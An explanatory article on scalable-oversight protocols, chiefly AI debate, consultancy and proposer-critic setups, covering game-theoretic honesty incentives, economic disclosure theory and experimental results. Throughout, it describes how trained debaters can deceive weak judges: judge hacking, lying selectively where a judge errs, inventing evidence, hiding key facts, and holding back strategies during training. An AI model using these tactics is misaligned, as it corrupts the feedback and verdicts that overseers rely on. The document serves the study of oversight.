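# How procedural choices decide who wins AI debate and critique protocols

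## How AI debate, consultancy and critique work

AI debate is a way of supervising AI systems. Two models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which one wins. In consultancy, only one model argues. In a proposer-critic protocol, one model gives an answer and another criticises it. Researchers study these protocols for questions that the judge cannot reliably answer alone. The judge's verdict can settle the question or serve as the score used to train the arguing models.

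### The problem of scoring answers one cannot check

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or rank a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. This works only if the raters can recognize good answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, RLHF will teach models to sound truthful whether or not they are.

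The difficulty grows as tasks become more complex. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) gave the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation, which a supervisor who does not understand the science can hardly score. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) defines it as giving AI systems accurate feedback during training even though human judges have limited skill and time.

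*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, and can recognise a good robot backflip without being able to demonstrate one. Tasks are harder still to supervise when the answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but its criticism might contain a mistake that the person also misses, so the criticism would need to be criticised too. In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches a statement that the judge can assess.

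### The 2018 proposal

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge, instructed, for example, to favour whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

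Their example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge leans towards Alice. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has no more arguments that it expects to change the judge's mind.

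The debate never covers beaches, seasons or the merits of Hawaii. A full case for either destination would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether a master's opening move is good but can watch two strong players finish the game and count the score. The path is informative only if both players are strong, because a weak opponent may fail to exploit a bad move.

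The proposal rests on one premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that in every Nash equilibrium of the game (a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own) both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting models will be about as capable as models trained with no safety measures. They support the proposal with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits and a theorem about idealised judges and perfect play.

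In this version of the game, no debater has to lie, because the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Many later experiments instead told each debater which side to take.

### One question under four protocols

Suppose a judge who can multiply but is poor at finding factors must decide whether 391 is prime. The correct answer is no, because 17 times 23 is 391.

Under **direct answering**, the judge sees only the question. It might try dividing by 3, 7 and 11, find that none divides the number evenly, and wrongly answer "prime". Experimenters use this as a baseline because a protocol that uses stronger models should beat the judge working alone.

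Under **consultancy** a single model, the consultant, argues for one answer. In the standard version the experimenters assign the answer, and half the time it is wrong. A consultant told to argue that 391 is prime can truthfully write that it is not divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13, and leave out 17, which does divide it. The judge reads the argument, in some versions asks questions, and then decides between "prime" and "not prime". If the judge happens to ask about 17, the argument fails. This kind of omission is common in practice. When Michael and colleagues used people as consultants and judges, they traced 52% of the judges' errors to consultants obscuring the relevant evidence. They had introduced consultancy as a worst-case stand-in for RLHF, in which the judge depends on one expert that it has no reason to trust.

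In **open consultancy**, the model picks the answer it will defend. A model that knows the number's factors would say "not prime" and show them. A model that mistakenly believes the number is prime would argue for "prime", and the judge would still hear only one side.

Under **debate**, a second model argues for "not prime" and writes that 17 times 23 is 391. The judge reads both cases, does the multiplication and picks an answer. The debater defending "prime" has no good reply, because the judge can see that 391 is the correct product. If the number were 397, which is prime, the debater arguing "not prime" would be lying. Its opponent could challenge it to name the factors, and the judge could multiply them and see that the product isn't 397. The 2018 premise holds in both cases because the dispute ends in a step the judge can check.

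Real debates are seldom this tidy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate about a short story that only the debaters could read. The question was why a family is travelling together. One debater answered that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other that they hope to make money. Each quoted a character in support, then accused the other of misreading the line it had quoted. The judge had to decide whose reading was more plausible from the excerpts alone.

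In a **proposer-critic protocol**, the proposer produces its own answer, say "391 is prime", with its reasoning. The critic reads it and replies that 391 = 17 × 23. The judge reads the question, the answer and the criticism, and decides whether the answer is correct. Because the judge does not have to choose between two rival answers, the format suits open-ended work such as writing a program.

The critic's role differs between experiments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree or disagree with the proposer, so both can win or both can lose. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach in its training runs. The critic gets a higher reward the more often the judge rejects the answer, so it always has a reason to object.

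Elasky and colleagues also distinguish these protocols from multi-agent debate, in which several models discuss a problem in rounds and then take a majority vote, with no weaker judge to persuade.

### Reaching a verdict and training a model

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person who asks a chatbot a question and decides whether to accept the reply is already judging something like a consultancy, in which one model argues and a less knowledgeable person asks questions. Adding an opponent might help that person decide correctly. The purpose of using debate this way is to reach a verdict, so all that matters is how often the verdict is right.

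Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The verdicts shape the model during training, and afterwards the model can state its answer without a debate. Buhl and colleagues sketch how a developer might build on this to argue that an AI research agent is safe. Debate training would teach the agent to be honest, and continued training during deployment would keep it honest. The argument also assumes, among other things, that the debaters do not hold back their best strategies during training and that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make the argument strongly.

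A protocol that helps supervisors judge answers may still work badly for training models. Michael noted in 2024 that experiments had basically shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the goal is for the trained models to become more accurate. A judge that does well with debaters that weren't trained against it may do badly with debaters that have learned over a long training run what persuades it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, accordingly describe their large study, which only prompted models to debate, as a proxy for the training they ultimately care about.

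Training on verdicts turns each verdict into a numerical reward. In the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a proposer called Alice solves a mathematics problem, a critic called Bob attacks the solution, and a weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes go to Alice, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. The training algorithm then adjusts the models so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. When the judge is a model, this is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. The reward doesn't require an answer key, which makes the method attractive for tasks that have none. The danger is that the algorithm rewards a convincing mistake as much as a correct answer. Winning by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking.

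Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, and results from both roles update the same weights. This is self-play, the approach that produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. Irving and colleagues liked it because each side faces an opponent that improves as it does. Arnesen and colleagues also used self-play, with a reward based on how confident the judge would be in a debater's side at the end.

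Training runs of this kind take a lot of compute, so many researchers use best-of-N sampling instead, which takes less. The model writes N versions of an argument, a scoring model ranks them by how persuasive the judge is likely to find them, and only the top one enters the debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used N = 16 in its main comparison. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment applied the method to both sides of a proposer-critic exchange, keeping the critic's most damaging critique and the proposer's solution that best survived critique. Arcadia considers good results under best-of-N necessary, but not sufficient, for a protocol to work in training. Best-of-N only selects from what the model already writes and carries nothing over between questions, so it may miss a trick that a trained model would learn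 once and use everywhere.

### What experiments measure

Experimenters mostly use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the judge. They report three quantities, which are easy to confuse.

Judge accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the known answer. Khan and colleagues measure it on debates between two copies of the same model, so that neither side is more skilled. For consultancy, they average judge accuracy over consultants assigned the right answer and those assigned the wrong one.

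Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, whether or not that debater is right. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so Khan and colleagues make each pair of debaters swap sides and average the results. They then convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A debater rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Computing a win rate requires no answer key, so it can serve as a training target on questions nobody has answered.

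The accuracy of the proposed answer is the share of questions on which the model's own answer is correct. A developer can learn something from it only when the model chooses what to argue, because experimenters who assign the sides fix this number themselves.

An invented example shows how the three can come apart. A proposer answers 100 problems and the judge accepts or rejects each answer.

| Stage | Correct answers proposed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
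|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 50 | 10 | 60% | 80% |
| After training against the judge alone | 55 | 54 | 35 | 89% | 64% |
| After training with an overbearing critic | 70 | 30 | 5 | 35% | 55% |

In the middle row, the proposer has learned to make wrong answers look right. Its win rate rises sharply while its answers and the judge's verdicts both get worse. Arcadia Alignment found part of this pattern on programming problems, where stronger selection against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate and lowered its accuracy. Kenton and colleagues saw the full pattern, including worse verdicts, in their 2026 training runs without a critic. In the bottom row, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject correct answers. The judge is now barely better than chance, yet the proposer gives more correct answers than it did at the start. This result might satisfy someone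 who wants the trained proposer, but not someone who needs the judge's verdicts.

Win rate and judge accuracy can also rise together. Judges became more accurate when Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive, but less accurate when they made consultants more persuasive.

A judge can have high accuracy without checking anything. If a proposer is right 90 times in 100, a judge that accepts every answer scores 90%. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. Kenton and colleagues (2026) use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the verdicts always match the truth and about 0 when they are unrelated to it.

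### The rules a designer has to fix

At OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, looked for mechanisms that would let evaluators get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. A mechanism here is a set of rules and payoffs. The designer cannot dictate what the models will argue, but can decide the following:

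1. What evidence the judge sees, and whether it can verify what the debaters quote.
2. Who speaks first and who speaks last, or whether both speak at once.
3. Who picks the side each model defends.
4. What earns a debater or critic its reward in training.
5. How many turns the exchange runs and how many words each turn may take. Khan and colleagues fixed three rounds, while Michael and colleagues let the judge continue at a small cost to its score.
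6. How far the debaters outmatch the judge.
7. Who judges, with what prior beliefs, and whether alone or on a panel.

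## When telling the truth is the winning strategy

A debate rewards honesty if defending the true answer is a debater's best strategy for winning. Game theory gives this condition a precise definition. A protocol can fail to meet it even when the judge's accuracy looks good.

### The debate game

The players are the two debaters. A debater's moves are its statements and, if the protocol lets it choose, the answer it defends. A strategy specifies what a debater will do for every question and every reply the opponent might make. The judge is part of the rules, not a player. It assigns each finished exchange a verdict, or a probability of each verdict if the judge is erratic. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the game is zero-sum.

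A best reply is a strategy that gives a debater its highest chance of winning against a particular opponent. In an equilibrium, each debater's strategy is a best reply to the other's. A designer wants truth-telling to be a best reply, so that a debater gains nothing by abandoning it.

Take a question with one true answer and one tempting false one. Suppose that the judge picks the true answer with probability a when the debaters disagree, and in effect tosses a coin when they agree. One debater's chance of winning is then:

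| | Opponent defends the true answer | Opponent defends the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the true answer | 1/2 | a |
| Defend the false answer | 1 − a | 1/2 |

Suppose a truthful debater beats a lying one with probability a. Switching from the false answer to the true one changes a debater's chance of winning from 1 − a to 1/2 against a truthful opponent, and from 1/2 to a against a lying one. The gain is a − 1/2 in both cases. If a is above 1/2, telling the truth is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, so both debaters tell the truth in the only equilibrium. If a is below 1/2, both lie in the only equilibrium.

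When experimenters assign the sides, a debater can't switch, but one can still compare how it fares on each side. It wins with probability a when it has the true answer and 1 − a when it has the false one. The payoff to honesty is the difference, a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. It is 0.6 when a is 0.8, zero when a is 0.5, and −0.4 when a is 0.3. (A judge with position bias needs a separate value of a for each speaking position.)

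The number *a* also depends on the debaters. It has to stay above one half when both sides argue as well as they can, and a test with untrained debaters can't show that it does.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because the truth there sounds implausible. Its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, and the average payoff to honesty is 0.56. But that average combines a payoff of 0.8 on most questions with a payoff of −0.4 on the remaining fifth, where lying is the better strategy.

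What a model learns from this judge depends on whether it can distinguish the two kinds of question. If it can't, it has to treat them all alike, and honesty is the better policy. If it can, even by a surface feature such as the topic, it does best by telling the truth on ordinary questions and lying on the others. Against a fully honest opponent, this mixed policy wins 50% of debates on ordinary questions and 70% on the others, or 54% overall. Reinforcement learning would strengthen this policy because its four-point edge, though small, is consistent.

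In self-play, the opponent learns the same habit of being honest where the judge was already good and deceiving where the judge most needed help. Each side then wins half its debates again, so the win rates don't reveal the problem. If the debaters choose their own answers, both give the false answer on a fifth of the questions, and the judge has no disagreement to alert it.

A judge that is right 65% of the time on every question is 13 points less accurate than the first judge, but its payoff to honesty is 0.3 everywhere, so debaters that learn their best replies will always tell the truth. Training would need more debates to pick out the weaker signal, but the first judge's higher average is not a good reason to prefer it. The choice should depend on the share of questions on which a falls below one half, which is hard to measure because nobody has the answers to the questions that call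 for oversight.

### Scoring a protocol by what it rewards

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose to measure the incentive directly. They run a protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Their metric, the agent score difference or ASD, is

ASD = log p_T − log p_F

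where p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the model has argued for that. If the judge believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1. A gullible judge can find both cases convincing.

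Simultaneous debate between identical debaters is an exception. The judge reads the same exchange whichever debater is being scored, so p_F = 1 − p_T. The ASD is then positive exactly when p_T is above one half, which matches the 2a − 1 formula. Judge accuracy and the truth-telling incentive are therefore nearly equivalent here, though they can differ widely in one-sided protocols.

Sudhir and colleagues use a protocol they call OpenTrust to show how widely judge accuracy and the ASD can differ. In OpenTrust, the model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. When they tried this on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so judge accuracy would be just as high even though the judge supervises nothing. The ASD is zero because the model earns full marks whatever it argues.

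They also object to the baselines. If the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see, a judge without a debate has less information than a judge with one, so beating that baseline proves little about the rules of debate. Many experimenters compare debate with consultancy instead. But debate may then win simply because the judge hears both sides, while in consultancy the judge hears only the wrong side half the time. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help a designer choose among several serious protocols.

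In a small trial on 100 school mathematics questions, GPT-4o-mini judged stronger models, some of which had a calculator. The table shows a version of the ASD that is based on Brier scores (squared errors of probability) and ranges from −2 to 2. The last column gives the score for the judge's own beliefs, where a perfect judge gets 0.

| Protocol | ASD | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
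| Judge alone | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

When the judge works alone, the ASD is the reward a model would get for agreeing with what the judge already believes. Debate raised the ASD by less than 0.2, on problems the judge could mostly solve unaided, so the trial is weak evidence for debate. Consultancy lowered the ASD by much more than debate raised it. Sudhir and colleagues suspect that the conversation left the judge open to manipulation, since a single argument with no conversation lowered the ASD far less.

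They also estimate how often a self-interested model would choose the truth, using the formula e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β)), where a small β means the model responds sharply to incentives. With β = 1, a model would argue for the truth about 80% of the time at an ASD of 1.4 and about 57% of the time at an ASD of 0.3. Models that scored better at persuading the judge also had a higher ASD in debate, but there was no consistent trend in consultancy.

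However, the benchmark reports an average, so like average accuracy it can hide poor results on some questions. In the example of the judge who does badly on a fifth of questions, the logarithmic ASD averages about 1.6 even though it is negative on that fifth. Sudhir and colleagues leave a worst-case version to future work, and note that a single piece of vulnerable code could be enough for a model to escape. They also had to tell models to argue honestly or dishonestly, so their figures assume that a model told to lie behaves like one that lies without being told.

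### What economists have proved about interested parties

Economists have long asked when a decision maker can rely on people who have a stake in the decision. In most of their models, these people have evidence that they can show or withhold but cannot forge.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) gives the most optimistic result. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, full revelation is the only equilibrium if, whatever the facts are, some speaker wants them known. If the listener ended up with a false belief, some informed party could prove the truth and would gain by doing so, so the situation could not be an equilibrium. A debate over two answers meets the condition because one debater always benefits from the truth. A consultancy fails it when the consultant is assigned the wrong answer, because the only speaker then benefits from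 hiding the truth. The argument also requires that the party who benefits from the truth knows the facts, can prove them without expense or effort, and faces a listener who recognises a proof.

In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, Lipman and Seppi (1995) study speakers who take turns and can prove only some of what they know. They find conditions under which the listener can still reach the right conclusion while knowing very little. When the speakers have conflicting interests, being able to prove a little is enough. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, describe the resulting equilibrium as one in which the listener believes a particular speaker unless the opponent refutes that speaker's claim.

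The dispute over whether 391 is prime fits this pattern if the judge rules "prime" unless the second debater names two factors. If the second debater is capable, the judge reaches the right verdict on any number without seeing a proof that it is prime. The rule works only if every false claim has a refutation and the second debater can find it.

Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, the adversarial procedure does strictly better, because an arbitrator who hears both parties can place the burden of proof on one of them when neither produces decisive evidence.

 

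Suppose two opposing parties are equally likely to be right. When party 1 is right, it can prove its case 90% of the time; party 2 can do so only 50% of the time. Each stays silent when it has no proof. If both are silent, the arbitrator should rule for party 2, because party 1 would probably have had proof if it were right. The arbitrator then errs only when party 1 is right but has no proof, which happens 5% of the time. A lone investigator who discovers the truth 70% of the time (the average of the two parties' rates) and guesses otherwise errs 15% of the time.

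The gain in this simplified case comes entirely from the gap between the parties. Improving party 2's evidence has no effect until it becomes better than party 1's, and every improvement after that helps. In the 1996 working paper of the same title, Shin attributes the advantage to these increasing returns. Two copies of one language model know the same things, but the question can still create a gap between them. A debater arguing that a number is not prime could easily show factors if it were right, so its failure to show any counts heavily against it.

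Other economists get less favourable results once evidence is costly. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, assume that a court compares each party's most favourable piece of evidence, while a neutral investigator averages a sample. The parties are better informed but the investigator is unbiased, so neither regime dominates.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) shows that adding a second speaker can leave the listener worse off, even if the two speakers have opposite interests. In the paper's model, each speaker may or may not have evidence, and discloses it if it is favourable enough. When messages cost nothing, a second speaker doesn't change what the first one discloses, so the listener gains whatever the second one adds. When disclosure is costly, the first speaker expects the second to move the listener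 towards the truth anyway. Showing moderately favourable evidence is then less worth the cost, so the first speaker discloses less. When concealment is costly instead, the effect reverses, and each speaker discloses more if it expects the other to. In AI training, a penalty on length resembles a disclosure cost and a penalty for omitting evidence resembles a concealment cost, so by this logic the penalty for omission is safer to combine with an opponent.

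*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues for using partisans because they have more reason to search for evidence. The decision maker can't observe how hard anyone searches and can pay only according to the final decision. If one investigator searches for both sides and finds evidence for each, the evidence cancels out, and the decision is the same as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying for that decision rewards idleness, while paying for a decision that favors either side gives the investigator a reason to stop after the first find. Two advocates, each paid when its own side wins, both have a reason to keep searching. Debate training has the same structure, because the reward depends only on the verdict and finding the flaw in an opponent's argument takes work.

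### A listener who can hear only two arguments

None of these results deals much with the format of the exchange. Glazer and Rubinstein study the format with an example small enough to solve completely. A listener must choose between two outcomes. Five equally weighted aspects each favour one outcome or the other, which makes 32 possible states. The right outcome is the one that at least three aspects favour. Both debaters know the state, but the listener doesn't. Debater 1 always wants outcome 1, and debater 2 always wants outcome 2.

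A debater can only prove that an aspect is in its favour, so it cannot lie. The listener has time for only two arguments in total, and commits in advance to a persuasion rule that sets who wins for each possible pair. The best rule produces the wrong outcome in the fewest states.

Suppose first that only debater 1 speaks and presents two arguments. If the listener accepts any two, debater 1 wins wrongly in all ten states where exactly two aspects favour it. The listener makes fewer errors by splitting the aspects into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and requiring both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with at least three aspects in its favour always has two in one group, so it never loses wrongly. A debater with only two wins wrongly in four states, which is the fewest errors any one-speaker rule can make.

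If the debaters instead make one argument each at the same time, the minimum is five errors. One rule that achieves this arranges the aspects in a circle and lets debater 2 win only if its argument is next to debater 1's. The right side always wins in 22 states. In the other ten, each debater has to guess what the other will say, so each side wins with probability one half, and each of these states counts as half an error.

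When debater 2 hears debater 1's argument before replying, the minimum falls to three. This rule achieves it:

| Debater 1 argues | Debater 2 wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour debater 1. If debater 1 argues aspect 2, debater 2 can answer only with 3 or 5. Neither favours debater 2, so debater 1 rightly wins. If only aspects 1 and 3 favour debater 1, debater 2 can answer 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, so debater 1 rightly loses. The rule fails in three cases. Debater 1 wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only 3 and 4, favour it, and wrongly loses when 1, 3 and 5 do.

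Under this rule, aspects 1 and 3 do not answer each other, although they carry equal weight, because a reply also reveals what the debater could not say. Only aspect 2 answers aspect 1, so a debater who replies with aspect 3 has in effect admitted that aspect 2 favours the other side. Glazer and Rubinstein found a similar instinct in students. They described a dispute over two television channels in which one side cites an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and asked 58 students whether to reply with Wednesday's report or Thursday's. About 69% chose Wednesday's, though both reports were equally favourable.

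Sequential debate makes fewer errors than simultaneous debate, but the errors differ in kind. If debater 1 always speaks first, the wrong side is certain to win in three states under the sequential rule, so a is zero there. The simultaneous rule gives no reason to prefer the truth in ten states, but a never falls below one half, so the false side is never the favourite.

The sequential advantage is also fragile. Few people would arrive at the rule in the table unprompted. If the rule must use an everyday distinction, for example by requiring a debater to answer an Asian city with another Asian city, the best sequential version makes seven errors, while a one-speaker rule using the same distinction still makes only four. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find no advantage for sequential disclosure in their model.

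The listener can get all 32 states right by checking one point if debater 1 is allowed to make claims without proving them. Debater 1 names three aspects that it claims are in its favour, and debater 2 wins only if it proves that one of those claims is false. If debater 1 has at least three favourable aspects, it can name three of them and win. If it has fewer, it must include a false claim, which debater 2 can expose. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this procedure only in passing, because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments, but it is close to a proposer-critic protocol.

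### Where language models break the assumptions

A rational listener can't be harmed, on average, by an adviser it is free to ignore, but GPT-4o-mini was. In the trial by Sudhir and colleagues, its beliefs scored −0.24 when it worked alone and −0.55 or worse after it questioned a consultant. The economic results also depend on the listener drawing the right conclusion from silence, as Shin's arbitrator does. A judge that weighs only the arguments presented loses that benefit. The economic models don't limit how much reasoning the listener can do, whereas the computational protocols build in such a limit.

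Another difficulty is getting the judge to commit to a rule. When Glazer and Rubinstein let the listener choose freely after hearing both arguments, the three-error rule was still an equilibrium, but there was also a more natural equilibrium with seven errors. A designer can write a rule into a model judge's prompt, but the judge may not apply it. A judge whose weights stay fixed during training does literally follow a constant rule, but nobody chose that rule, and the debaters have the whole training run to find where it goes wrong.

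The assumption that speakers cannot fabricate evidence fails most plainly for language models, which can invent a quotation or report a calculation they never made as easily as they can cite a real one. Some economists do allow for distortion. In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet let the parties inflate their evidence at a cost, and which procedure is better depends on what the arbiter wants. A language model loses nothing by inventing evidence unless the judge can catch it. Letting the judge check quotations against the source restores the assumption for the quotations, but not for anything else the debater writes.

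## What evidence the judge can see and check

Debaters can invent evidence, so a designer has to decide which of their statements the judge can check. At a minimum, the judge must be able to see some evidence. Irving and colleagues illustrated this with a coin toss: debating whether the coin came up heads is pointless if the judge never sees the coin. Experimenters have tried four rules for what the judge can check.

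| Rule | What the judge can check | What a dishonest debater can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments only | Whether the arguments hang together | Invent facts |
| Verified quotations | Whether the quoted words are in the source | Quote selectively or misread the quotation |
| Limited queries | A few factual claims that the judge picks | Gain credit for true claims that prove nothing |
| Full access | Anything, given enough time and skill | Exploit the judge's lack of time or skill |

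A judge without full access has less information than the debaters. Experimenters often create this gap on purpose. In 2018 models were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues suggested replacing a debater that "thinks better" with one that "knows more".

### Debates about pictures

In the first debate experiment, Irving and colleagues showed images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to two programs but not to the judge. One program claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns revealing single pixels, and the judge then chose whichever of the two digits better fitted those pixels. The programs had to show each pixel accurately but could choose pixels that would mislead the judge.

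Irving and colleagues trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from a few random pixels and then left it unchanged. The untrained debaters searched for good moves by trying thousands of continuations against the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, if any wrong digit counts for the liar | Honest wins, if the liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
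| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the liar argued for each of the nine false digits in a separate game, and the honest player won the image only if it won all nine games. Making the liar commit to a digit still helped the honest player a great deal, because the liar could not then switch to a digit that better fit the pixels already revealed.

The lies that worked best were that a 5 was an 8 and that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of a stroke. Without that rule, an honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing an empty spot where an 8 has a stroke.

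Irving and colleagues also tried an informal game in which people debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. The debaters could say anything, but each could reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice says that a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, he in effect admits that she is right, so Alice can make many claims without using her own pixel. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they did not test this formally. The logic is the same as in Lipman and Seppi's economic model.

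The digit experiment has a weak baseline because it compares debate with random pixels rather than with pixels picked by a single helper. Researchers who recently rebuilt the experiment added the single-helper comparison. They used digits, clothing and colour photographs, divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. In open consultancy, one program chose both the answer and all four cells.

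When the judge had trained only on random cells, the debater that proposed an answer was right 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often than the consultant under the strongest possible play. This was largely because a strong consultant found the rare cells that fooled the judge. Averaging the judge's opinion over random cells, with no skilled helper, came within three points of the best debate result on every set of images.

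When the researchers trained the judge on the cells that the programs actually chose and showed it the proposed answer, debate's advantage disappeared. On digits, the judge's accuracy was 93.3% to 94.1% in two-turn debates, depending on the scoring rule, and 94.4% in consultancy. In this setting, the opponent mainly protected a judge that had not been trained on evidence selected by the programs. The result may not carry over to text, because a few random lines of a book seldom answer a question about the plot, whereas four random cells of a picture reveal something about it.

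Related work also trains the judge against hostile evidence, and this gives formal guarantees. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022), a classifier called Arthur sees only the parts of an image that another program selects. Merlin selects parts that help Arthur name the right class, while Morgana selects parts that lead it to the wrong one. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on using some meaningless patch to stand for "cat". Morgana can break this code by finding the same patch in a picture of a dog. Arthur's success rate with Merlin and the rate at which Morgana fools it can be used to calculate a minimum for how much Merlin's selections reveal about the class. The guarantee has a gap, which *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) restates. For some distributions of features, Merlin can do well with features that are equally common in both classes.

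In *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), two models that can see a picture debate a question about it before a judge model that reads only text. They debate only when their answers differ, and each defends the answer it gave. The judge has to rely on their arguments alone because it can't check their descriptions against the picture.

### The hidden story

The most widely used design for text hides a story from the judge and draws its questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about texts several thousand words long. Experimenters select questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but everyone got right with unlimited time. They keep the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The stories are old science fiction, so general knowledge helps little. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates with confidence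 between 45% and 55%.

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Debaters could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation. The software highlighted quotations in yellow so the judge knew they were verbatim, and listed them beside the debate in the order they appear in the story. Consultants had twice the space. GPT-4 replaced the human debaters in some sessions, but people judged every session.

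| Session | Number | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% |

Guessing would score 50%, and Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5% because some questions were ambiguous. The gap between human debate and human consultancy is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The comparison also wasn't fully controlled, because the team introduced consultancy in June, after months of debates, and the participants had changed by then.

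Debate brought no gain with GPT-4, partly because GPT-4 handled evidence badly. It quoted less than half as much per round as humans did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who reached the right answer in 87% of sessions with a dishonest GPT-4 consultant, compared with 74% with an honest one. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time.

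A few months later, Khan and colleagues got a clear gain from model debaters. Their debaters were two copies of GPT-4 Turbo, each using the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The debaters put quotations between special tags, and a program searched for the words in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It marked quotations with an exact match as verified and the rest as unverified. The researchers instructed the judge to trust only verified quotations.

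The main test used 47 questions. Twenty-one people gave 953 verdicts on them, and GPT-4 Turbo also served as a judge. (The human score without any transcript comes from a separate set of 24 questions.)

| What the judge had | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% |

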